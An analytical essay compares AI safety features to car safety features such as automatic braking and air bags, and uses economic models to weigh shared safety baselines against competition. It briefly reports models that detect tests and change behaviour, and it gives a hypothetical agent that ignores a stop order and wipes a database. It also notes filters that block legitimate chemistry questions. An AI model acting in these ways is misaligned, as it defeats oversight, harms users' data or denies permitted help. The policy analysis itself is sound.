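# Should AI Safety Features Be Shared Industry Baselines or Competitive Differentiators?

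## What it means to share safety or to sell it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a car system that scans the road ahead with radar, cameras or lasers and applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. It began as an expensive extra. Volvo (2008), for instance, announced a package of driver aids, automatic braking among them, which cost American buyers $1,695 on three of its models. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body that US insurers fund, later traced how the feature spread. According to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), AEB was standard on 6% of vehicle series in model year 2015 and optional on another 33%. By model year 2023 it was standard on 78% and optional on 10%. (A series is a model line, and HLDI counts each line once however many cars it sells, so these are not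 shares of sales.)

In 2008, Volvo used AEB as a differentiator, a feature that sets a firm's product apart from its rivals' and wins customers. Today AEB is close to being a safety baseline, a minimum level of safety that every firm in an industry is supposed to meet, by agreement or by law. Whether a feature is a differentiator or a baseline depends on what rivals do and has little to do with whether the buyer pays extra. Volvo launched another model in 2008, the XC60, with low-speed automatic braking as standard equipment. Although every XC60 buyer got the technology, it was still a differentiator within the industry, and Volvo advertised it as unique.

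A baseline also sets a level of performance, which the feature's name does not specify. The XC60's system worked at up to 19 mph. A federal rule completed in 2024 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires systems that activate at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting both cars and pedestrians in a series of tests. Both count as AEB. This is why NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, can call AEB standard on almost all light-duty vehicles while proposing to give the major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than before, to comply with the rule. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems perform poorly at high speed and in low light. A coalition of consumer, health and insurance groups objected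 to the delay in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), which cites NHTSA for the figure that 90% of new cars have "some form of AEB", a figure that does not show how many meet the rule.

Companies that build AI systems face the same choice as Volvo and its rivals. A company that finds a better way to stop its model from helping criminals can advertise the method, agree with its competitors that all of them will use it, or wait for a government to require it. People disagree about which of these arrangements produces safe AI systems, and under what conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the car industry because it has tried all three, sometimes on a single feature.

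### What AI companies do about safety

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They normally test a new model before releasing it to the public. Staff or outside testers check for dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks, for example to see whether it can guide a novice through growing a pathogen or break into a company's network without human help. Other tests concern the model's conduct, such as whether it stops when a user tells it to.

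A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Labs usually set capability thresholds, which describe in advance a dangerous ability, for example giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The lab then states what it will do if a model has that ability, such as block certain requests, guard the model against theft, or hold back the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, describes the frameworks as setting out tests and measures that developers "intend to implement". Because a framework states intentions, a reader cannot tell from the document alone whether the lab followed it. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its *Common Elements of Frontier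 AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

AI safety tests differ from crash tests in two ways. The lab usually writes the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass. The result also may not carry over to ordinary use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A carmaker has to deliberately program a car to do this, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions software.

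### Four arrangements, from least to most compulsory

When a firm uses a safety feature as a selling point, it controls the feature's design, testing and advertising. Volvo chose the 19 mph limit for the XC60, tested the system itself and wrote the advertisement. If the system had been worse, Volvo would have lost some customers, or perhaps none, since few buyers could have measured the difference. Laws on false advertising and defective products still apply, but they do not require a firm to offer the feature. An AI lab that promotes its model as the most careful on the market is in the same position.

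Under independent ratings, someone other than the seller measures safety. In the United States, the main private rater of cars is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. It chooses the tests, publishes the grades and can make the tests harder whenever it wants. AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025) recounts that the IIHS tested automatic brakes at 12 and 25 mph for years, then dropped that test in 2022 after nearly every vehicle did well on it. The Chevrolet Tahoe and the Nissan Altima did poorly on the tougher test that replaced it. Their makers could still sell them, so a bad grade hurts a firm only as much as it puts off customers.

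NHTSA also runs a ratings programme, the New Car Assessment Program, which uses a checkmark to recommend driver-assistance technologies that meet its requirements (Federal Register, 2025). When NHTSA proposed a similar checkmark for how well a car protects pedestrians it hits, IIHS (2023) replied that a voluntary pass-or-fail scheme would not work well, because makers of the worst vehicles would stay out and makers of cars with no hope of passing would have no reason to make small improvements. How strongly a rating pushes firms to improve therefore depends on whether the rater can grade firms that would rather not take part and whether buyers can see how all the firms rank.

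AI has a rating of this kind, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. A panel of experts grades the companies, but those that fail can still release models. The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

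A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by firms to meet a safety target that no law requires. The kind that matters here is joint, with many rivals making the same promise. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make AEB standard on nearly all their new light vehicles, and they later kept that promise. According to IIHS (2016), NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry, and after a series of meetings the group settled on a level of performance that IIHS's track tests already measured. The pledge therefore took its pass mark from a rating, which shows that these arrangements can overlap. Each maker had to attest that its own system met the standard, as IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) explains, while IIHS and NHTSA published yearly progress figures and Consumer Reports helped to monitor progress. The announcement named no penalty, but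 a maker that fell behind would have faced some pressure, because its low percentage would have appeared in a public table beside its rivals' high ones.

The nearest AI equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more have joined since. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and each writes its own. This promise is looser than the one the carmakers made, because two labs can both keep it while setting quite different thresholds. It therefore creates a common practice but not necessarily a common level of safety.

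A mandate is a legal safety requirement, backed by penalties, that firms must meet to keep selling. Congress ordered a rule for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA wrote the details. Firms can still influence how strict a rule is by commenting on a draft and petitioning against the final text. In the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA answered such petitions by clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in one pedestrian test, and it denied other requests. A mandate can still involve self-reporting, as American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. But NHTSA can test a car afterwards, and a maker whose car fails must recall it and may be fined. For AI, California and the European Union have begun to turn parts of the safety frameworks into legal duties.

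Firms can still compete above the minimum. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, a February 2025 release, reports that an optional braking system on the Mercedes-Benz E-Class earned the top grade, while the car's standard system earned the second-best. AEB was ordinary by then, but buyers still had to pay extra for the better version. One product can therefore include both a baseline and a differentiator, and much of the argument about AI is about where to draw the line between them.

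### Safety for the customer and safety for everyone else

Automatic brakes protect the buyer and, as Volvo noted in its marketing, the people in the car ahead. By contrast, a lower, softer front end on a pickup truck greatly benefits a pedestrian it hits but does almost nothing for the driver. The pedestrian's injury is a third-party harm, meaning it falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. The harm to the victim of an AI-assisted attack is also a third-party harm.

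US pedestrian deaths rose by more than 46% in the 2010s, and *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, by the legal scholar Gregory Shill, finds growing evidence that larger vehicles played a key part. Carmakers earn higher margins on large vehicles, and buyers like the comfort. Shill argues that telling buyers about the danger to others would not be enough, because buyers do not bear the cost. IIHS, which rates vehicles for safety, reached much the same conclusion about ratings. It told NHTSA in 2023 that ratings work for people who want to protect their families, but that it may be too optimistic to expect the same enthusiasm for protecting people outside the car, and it asked for a mandate on pedestrian protection.

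If buyers do not care about strangers, the fast spread of pedestrian detection needs explaining. According to HLDI, braking systems that detect pedestrians were standard on 77% of vehicle series by model year 2023, only a point behind AEB in general. Part of the reason is probably that pedestrian detection can share sensors and software with a system the buyer already wanted. IIHS had also made it a condition of its awards, which carmakers like to advertise. A lower hood, by contrast, changes the look of the truck that the customer came to buy. The figures suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which firms are most likely to neglect outsiders when protecting them requires the customer to pay more or give up something they want.

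AI models raise the same issue. Some safety features protect the customer, such as those that keep a model from inventing facts or deleting a user's files. Others, such as refusing to help with a weapon or staying under human control, mostly protect people who may never have used the model. A lab can have strong commercial reasons to work on the first kind of safety and weak ones to work on the second. A customer will soon notice an invented legal citation and can switch to a rival, while someone whose hospital loses its records to an attack has no business to take elsewhere and may never learn which model the attacker used. Refusals can even lose sales, because a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will sometimes block a chemistry student. And since the worst outcomes are rare, a lab might skip a precaution for years before anyone outside could tell.

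The two kinds of safety overlap. An AI agent that ignores an order to stop and wipes a database is out of human control, and it hurts the customer first, so work on that problem may well sell. Where the two kinds don't overlap, companies' grades are roughly what one would expect. In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven of nine companies did better on "current harms" than on "existential safety", which concerns catastrophes such as losing control of advanced AI. The other two failed both. The best grades were a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety.

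These grades are weak evidence about motives. Current harms can also fall on bystanders, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control over a very capable model, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than neglect. According to AAP's summary of the 2026 international report, models invent facts less often than before but have become able to write harmful code and find software flaws that criminals can exploit. This contrast is also weak evidence about motives.

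### The two leading positions

Some argue that competition can make all firms safer, because a lab that wins customers by being careful gives its rivals a reason to copy it. Anthropic has called this a "race to the top". Supporters of this view want safety to remain a competitive advantage, since that incentive may lead a firm to go well past any minimum the whole industry would accept.

The other position is that only a shared minimum standard binds the least careful firm, whose model can hurt people no matter how safe other firms' models are. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom. Steven Adler argues in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor".

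## What economic theory predicts

Whether labs should compete on safety or share a minimum standard depends largely on whether buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and on who is harmed when an unsafe product fails. Economists studied both questions long before anyone applied them to AI. Their results support competition under some assumptions and shared standards under others.

### Products whose quality buyers cannot see

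*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In its used-car example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality score to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Every car could therefore be sold to the benefit of both sides, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay no more than about 0.56. At any price above zero, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

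The market collapse depends on buyers being able to judge a product only by the average quality of all products on sale. In Akerlof's account, a good product raises that average, so most of the reward goes to sellers as a group and very little to the seller who supplied it. Similarly, an AI lab that adds a safeguard nobody can see pays the whole cost, but the benefit is a slightly better reputation for AI in general.

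AI labs choose how much safety to build, unlike the car owners in Akerlof's model, who cannot change the quality of what they sell. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, modelled firms that do choose their quality. To keep making a good product that customers cannot inspect beforehand, a firm needs to earn a premium on it. When firms compete for market share, price cuts can eliminate that premium and, with it, the incentive to maintain quality. Kranton argues that industry associations may be important because they can set standards, limit entry and punish members who fall short. Such associations are common in European professions, but in the United States, mostly only the government may regulate relations among firms.

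Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand works because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again. A "race to the top" relies on roughly the same mechanism, so it requires customers to find out eventually that a product was bad. They are likely to find out when a model invents facts, but not when a lab does too little testing of whether its model would help someone build weapons.

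### When a minimum standard helps

A licence sets a minimum quality standard, and sellers who fall below it have to leave the market. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, Leland (1979) used Akerlof's set-up to ask when such a standard makes people better off. In the blog Healthcare Economist's worked example of the model, the sellers are doctors whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and better doctors give up more by practising. Since patients cannot tell doctors apart, all doctors charge the same fee, and the best ones choose not to practise.

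If practising doctors are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 0.6, their average quality is 0.3. A minimum of 0.2 removes the worst third and raises the average to 0.4. Patients will now pay more, partly because the doctors are better and partly because there are fewer of them. The higher fee draws in some doctors from above 0.6, but care is still scarcer than it was before the minimum.

Leland found that a minimum quality standard raises welfare in some markets and lowers it in others. It helps most where buyers care a lot about differences in quality, where they would buy almost as much at a higher price, and where extra quality is cheap to provide. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that a minimum may or may not help, but showed that some of Leland's stronger conclusions, including that licensing is always desirable, do not hold if suppliers' opportunity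 costs fall instead of rising. For AI, the doubtful condition is that extra quality is cheap. A filter on dangerous requests may cost little, while holding back a finished model for three months costs a great deal, so the theory could favour a minimum for the filter but not for the delay.

Leland also concluded that an industry that writes its own standard will probably set it too high. The usual worry about AI labs is that they will set theirs too low. Both could be right, depending on who is harmed. In Leland's model, bad quality hurts buyers, who pay less for it, so sellers as a group gain from a high standard because it raises average quality and reduces competition. If the harm falls on people other than the buyers, buyers won't pay for the improvement, and the sellers' only remaining reason to want a high standard is to shut out competitors.

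Firms also have to be willing to police one another. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that the incentive to form a self-regulating body weakens as membership grows and monitoring gets more expensive. The small number of frontier labs strengthens that incentive, but the difficulty of checking what a rival did during its own training runs and tests probably matters more.

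### What a minimum does to the best firms

Leland's minimum quality standard works by removing the worst sellers. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) found that such a standard can also change what the best sellers do. In Ronnen's model, firms compete on both quality and price, and quality is a fixed cost that does not grow with each unit sold. The model also assumes that buyers can tell better products from worse ones.

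In Ronnen's model, one firm sells a good product and another sells a cheap, poor one. Both can charge high prices because they attract different customers. A legal minimum standard forces the second firm to improve its product, which makes the two products closer substitutes and pushes both firms to cut prices. To reduce this price competition, the better firm raises its own quality, even though it already met the standard, but it restores only part of the original gap. Prices fall relative to quality, and all consumers end up better off. Ronnen notes that the case for a minimum is stronger still for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer. If AI worked like this, firms could share a safety baseline and still compete on safety, because the baseline would lead the safest firm to improve further.

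Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, keeps the fixed costs but changes how the firms compete. Under Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price settles at whatever level sells that amount. With this one change, a mild minimum quality standard always lowers total welfare. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, attribute the difference to firms competing less fiercely over quantity than over price.

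Lambertini and Tampieri then included harm to outsiders in the model and found that a minimum quality standard became worthwhile again once that harm was large enough. In their worked example, the standard raises the quality of the worse product by 10%, the quality of the better product by less than 0.2%, and total welfare by 0.6%. The harm they model is pollution, which grows with the amount produced regardless of the product's quality. This is only a rough match for AI, where the harm would come from the missing safeguard itself.

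Other variants of the model give different results. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, products differ in style as well as quality, and the higher-quality firm responds to a minimum standard by lowering its own quality. Pezzino found that when three domestic firms compete on quantity, a minimum standard raises average quality but lowers welfare. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, if the higher-quality firm can commit to a level of quality before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. AI labs likewise published their safety frameworks before California and the European Union turned parts of them into legal duties, but labs can rewrite their frameworks, which makes them much weaker commitments than the one in the model.

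It is unclear whether AI is closer to Ronnen's market or Valletti's. Labs publish prices and undercut each other, as Ronnen's firms do. But they also have to secure chips well in advance, which limits how much they can sell and makes the market more like Valletti's. So theory does not settle whether a minimum standard would push the leading labs to do more.

### Two labs and one safeguard

Buyers can judge quality in Ronnen's and Valletti's models but not in Leland's. None of these models covers a safeguard whose absence hurts someone other than the buyer. A small example with made-up numbers can show all these possibilities. Two labs each earn 10, and each decides whether to keep or skip a safeguard that costs 2.

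| | Both keep it | One skips it | Both skip it | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: buyers see the safeguard | 8 and 8 | skipper 6, rival 12 | 10 and 10 | none |
| Case B: buyers cannot see it, and the labs share the damage | 8 and 8 | skipper 11, rival 3 | 6 and 6 | none |
| Case C: buyers cannot see it, and outsiders suffer the damage | 8 and 8 | skipper 13, rival 5 | 10 and 10 | 6 per skipper |

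In Case A, a lab that skips the safeguard alone saves 2 but loses 4 in sales to its rival, so it earns 6 instead of 8. If the rival has already skipped it, a lab that keeps the safeguard earns 12 instead of 10. Each lab therefore keeps the safeguard whatever the other does, without a pledge or a law. The labs would earn more, 10 each, if both dropped it, and only competition stops them. An agreement between them could therefore make the products less safe.

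In Case B, buyers cannot see the safeguard. If only one lab skips it, that lab saves 2 and can use the advantage to take 3 in sales from its rival. But each lab that skips also does 2 of damage to every lab, including itself, for instance through an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. The lab that skips therefore ends up with 11 and its careful rival with 3. If both skip, each gets 6, compared with 8 if neither does. Each lab does better by skipping whatever the other does, since 11 is more than 8 and 6 is more than 3. Both want a common baseline because they would get 8 instead of 6, but each is tempted to break it.

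A penalty deters labs from skipping if the expected penalty is more than 3, the gain from skipping. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one in four labs that skip, the fine has to exceed 12. Labs should be willing to agree to this because an enforced baseline leaves each of them with 8 instead of 6.

The two labs might both keep the safeguard even without a fine if they face the same choice every year and can see what the other did. Suppose each lab keeps the safeguard until the other skips it, and then skips it every year after that. A lab that cheats by skipping first gains 3 once and then loses 2 in every later year. Cheating does not pay as long as the lab values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. The threat of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent if a lab can hide its cheating for several years.

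Case C differs from Case B only in the damage, which is now 6 for each lab that skips the safeguard and falls entirely on outsiders. If one lab skips, it gets 13 and its rival gets 5. If both skip, each gets 10, more than the 8 each would get with the safeguard, while outsiders lose 12. The total for everyone is 16 with the safeguard and 8 without it, but the labs bear none of the outsiders' loss. They therefore have no reason to want a baseline. The threat that worked in Case B, "if you skip, I will skip too", is useless here because both labs prefer that outcome to keeping the safeguard.

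The expected penalty must now exceed 5, which is higher than in Case B because the skipper no longer bears 2 of the damage itself. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 20, twice what a lab earns, and the pressure for it has to come from outside the industry. Liability could also deter skipping. If each skipper had to compensate its victims in full, it would pay 6, making skipping unprofitable. If victims could trace the harm to the right lab only half the time, the expected bill would fall to 3 and skipping would be profitable again.

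### Models of an AI race

Economists and AI researchers have built more elaborate models of labs racing towards very advanced AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each of which has some level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds another team winning.

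Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Skill ranges evenly from 0 to μ, there are n teams, and e measures the enmity between them. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. Lowering safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a skill range of 2 and full enmity (e = 1), s is 1 and there is no disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers that chance to 20%.

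In the two-team example, more information surprisingly raises the risk of disaster, from zero when neither team knows its own skill to 33% when each knows its own and 42% when both teams' skills are public. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The most important assumption is the scoring rule, under which safety always slows a team and never adds to its score. No customer in the model prefers the safer team, so Case A cannot arise.

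Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the general argument without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which "all agents would be better off if they could all cooperate" but each believes that it gains by defecting (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). This describes Case B exactly, but not Case C, where the labs are better off if they all defect and the people who would gain from cooperation have no say. Felstead, also drawing on their paper, grants that labs may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear regulation, but adds that fierce competition could distort that motive.

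Two models from 2026 give more reason for hope about voluntary restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather slow down even if it cares only about profit. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. These results assume that firms can see their rivals' progress. If a firm can hide a new AI model for a while before releasing it, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

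*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies visibility more closely in a model where a firm that stops developing can never start again. If a firm's rival sees at once that it has stopped, the race ends by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may carry on until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to follow. A firm also has less reason to stop if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never does, and when trust between the firms is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. More transparency does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

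Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The difference is mostly that Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals do and can respond. This suggests that labs should show each other whether they are keeping to a safety baseline, and that publishing how close they are to a breakthrough may be less helpful.

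### Too much regulation, or too little

Requiring developers to be careful can also do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers choose to play safe or unsafe over many rounds. Safe developers spend resources on precautions, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that becomes more likely the more often they cut corners. As a simple illustration, a developer that works twice as fast as a safe one but has a 30% chance of losing everything still produces 1.4 times as much on average, ignoring what the safe one spends on precautions. If the chance of losing everything is 60%, it produces only 0.8 times as much. Requiring everyone to be safe would therefore lower average output in the first case and raise it in the second.

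This gives an argument for voluntary commitments over a general law, since developers that know their own risks can commit to precautions when these are worthwhile. But the argument depends on the model's stated assumption that only the unsafe developer bears the risk. A developer risking only its own project can judge whether the risk is worth taking. If the setback is an attack on a hospital, the hospital bears a risk it never accepted, and the developer's willingness to take that risk doesn't show whether it is worth taking.

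*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of this game in which an unsafe developer may be exposed and then sell nothing that round. Suppose two developers share 12 per round in proportion to their speed, safety costs 1, and an unsafe developer is twice as fast. If both are safe, each earns 5. If only one is unsafe, it earns 8 unless exposed, so skipping safety is more profitable while the chance of exposure is below three in eight. A prize for finishing first, which this example omits, would raise that threshold. Exposure can therefore turn a hidden safeguard into something like Case A, if customers react as strongly as the model assumes.

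People do not always play these games as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a stylised race against an opponent. They considered their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is modest evidence about companies, which have lawyers and investors, unlike the participants. But it suggests that firms trying to catch up have the most reason to break a safety baseline.

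### A safety rule that leaves speed alone

Most proposed baselines cover testing and safeguards but leave each lab free to choose how fast it develops AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines that choice. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that reaches very advanced AI earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

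Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For an industry that acts as one, the required reduction equals the loss from waiting, r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a lab in a race, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds. The loss from waiting is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the business a lab can take from its rivals by arriving early. With three labs, a prize worth half the industry's value and κ at 0.075, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what an industry acting as one would require.

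In the main scenario, the racing labs spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

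Gan also modeled raising every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% with no speed limit. The risk fell from 75% to about 54%, but the labs sped up and put 75% of their computing power into research. With the same safety spending and a common speed rule, the risk was about 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but has no penalties or speed limit. In the model, such an accord can reduce risk but leaves the incentive to race as strong as before.

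These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%. If the starting risk is below roughly 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but these are not directly comparable because they do not assume a full-speed race. Customers also do not affect the labs' payoffs, so a lab in this model cannot win business by being careful.

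### Finding the right case for a real safeguard

In most of these AI models, safe labs gain no extra customers, which excludes Case A. Most also exclude Case C, because the labs themselves lose everything in a disaster. That leaves some version of Case B. The models may therefore overstate the danger of competition if customers do reward careful labs. They may also overstate the labs' own interest in a baseline if much of the damage would fall on people outside the industry.

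No economic model can show which case a real safeguard belongs to. That depends on how many customers a lab would lose by skipping it, how much damage would spread to other labs, how much would fall on strangers, and how likely anyone is to notice. A safeguard can also belong to more than one case. For example, protecting an AI model from theft protects the lab's own property, so every lab will do some of it. But customers can hardly judge how well the protection works, and the thief's victims may be strangers. A lab could sensibly spend enough to protect its investment and still spend far less than those victims would want.

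The case that applies to a safeguard can also change over time. A trustworthy rating can make a hidden safeguard visible, and a successful lawsuit can make the lab pay for damage that outsiders would otherwise bear. The loss of sales in Case A is probably the easiest of the deciding quantities to detect, since it should show up in customers' choices and the prices they are willing to pay.

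## Whether buyers pay for safety

If customers reward careful firms, as in Case A of the two-lab example, we should see it in what customers buy and how much they pay. Carmakers have advertised safety since the 1950s, so car sales provide a long record of how buyers respond. For years the industry cited one episode as proof that buyers don't reward safety.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 models with an advertising campaign about surviving crashes. Every car came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly on impact, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could add crash padding for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and by March Ford was running new advertisements about styling and performance. The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56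 Ford!"*, which describes one of the safety advertisements, reports that many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the safety package "a miserable failure".

Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, checked this story against sales figures. According to Ford, buyers ordered the padding on 45% of its 1956 cars, and one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though another count that Ronan cites puts belts at 11.2%. By comparison, only 25% of buyers took an automatic transmission when Ford first offered one in 1951, and power steering started at 4%. Padding had the advantage of costing much less than a transmission, but an option that nearly half of buyers chose was hardly a failure. Belt sales might have been higher if Ford had had enough belts. Robert McNamara, the executive behind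 the campaign, told Congress that buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month suddenly needed to supply 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers stocked.

The campaign probably did not drive buyers away either. Ford's share of the US market rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM), which owns Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. Both companies sold fewer cars because the whole market shrank. Chevrolet had also just restyled its cars, while Ford had hardly changed its own. None of this proves that safety brought in extra customers. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, and 14% of buyers in a company survey named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford, but both figures come from Ford, which ran the campaign.

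It is less clear why Ford gave up. Ronan reports the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would hurt car sales in general. If that is true, it is an example of the danger in Case A, where rivals earn more if they all stop competing on safety.

Even so, about six in seven Ford buyers went without belts, and only 5 to 7% of buyers across the industry chose them. GM had planned not to offer belts but changed its mind after Ford's launch, so competition did spread the feature. But it did not ensure that the belts worked. When the testing group Consumers Union tried 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed minimum performance standards, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buyers could not tell a good belt from a bad one by looking at it, the same problem as in Akerlof's used-car market.

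### How air bags became a selling point

An air bag is even harder to judge than a belt, because the owner sees it work only in a serious crash. In 1970, GM told the government that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1975. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces what happened to that plan. GM cut its target for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million cars to 150,000, and in the end built about 10,000 cars with air bags over three model years. Invention & Technology gives the exact number as 10,321, at prices from $181 on a 1974 Buick to $300 on a 1976 Cadillac, and adds that GM had tooled up to make 100,000 a year. (Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000, including Chevrolets in a fleet trial.)

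GM blamed its low air bag sales on a lack of demand, though its officials acknowledged that the company's failure to promote air bags was partly responsible. The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, an allegation Invention & Technology calls bizarre given how much GM had spent on engineering. NHTSA later commissioned a study from Booz, Allen and Hamilton, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing Effort* (1983), which drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It found that sellers first had to calm the fears and doubts that led people to dismiss air bags as poor value. Many buyers may have doubted that air bags would save them, so GM's low sales don't show that buyers placed little value on surviving a crash.

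Small production runs also kept air bags expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1980 GM estimate of $1,100 per car if the company made 100,000 systems and $650 to $700 if it made 400,000. A feature sold as an extra can look like poor value partly because so few people buy it. A shared baseline removes that obstacle by putting the feature in every car.

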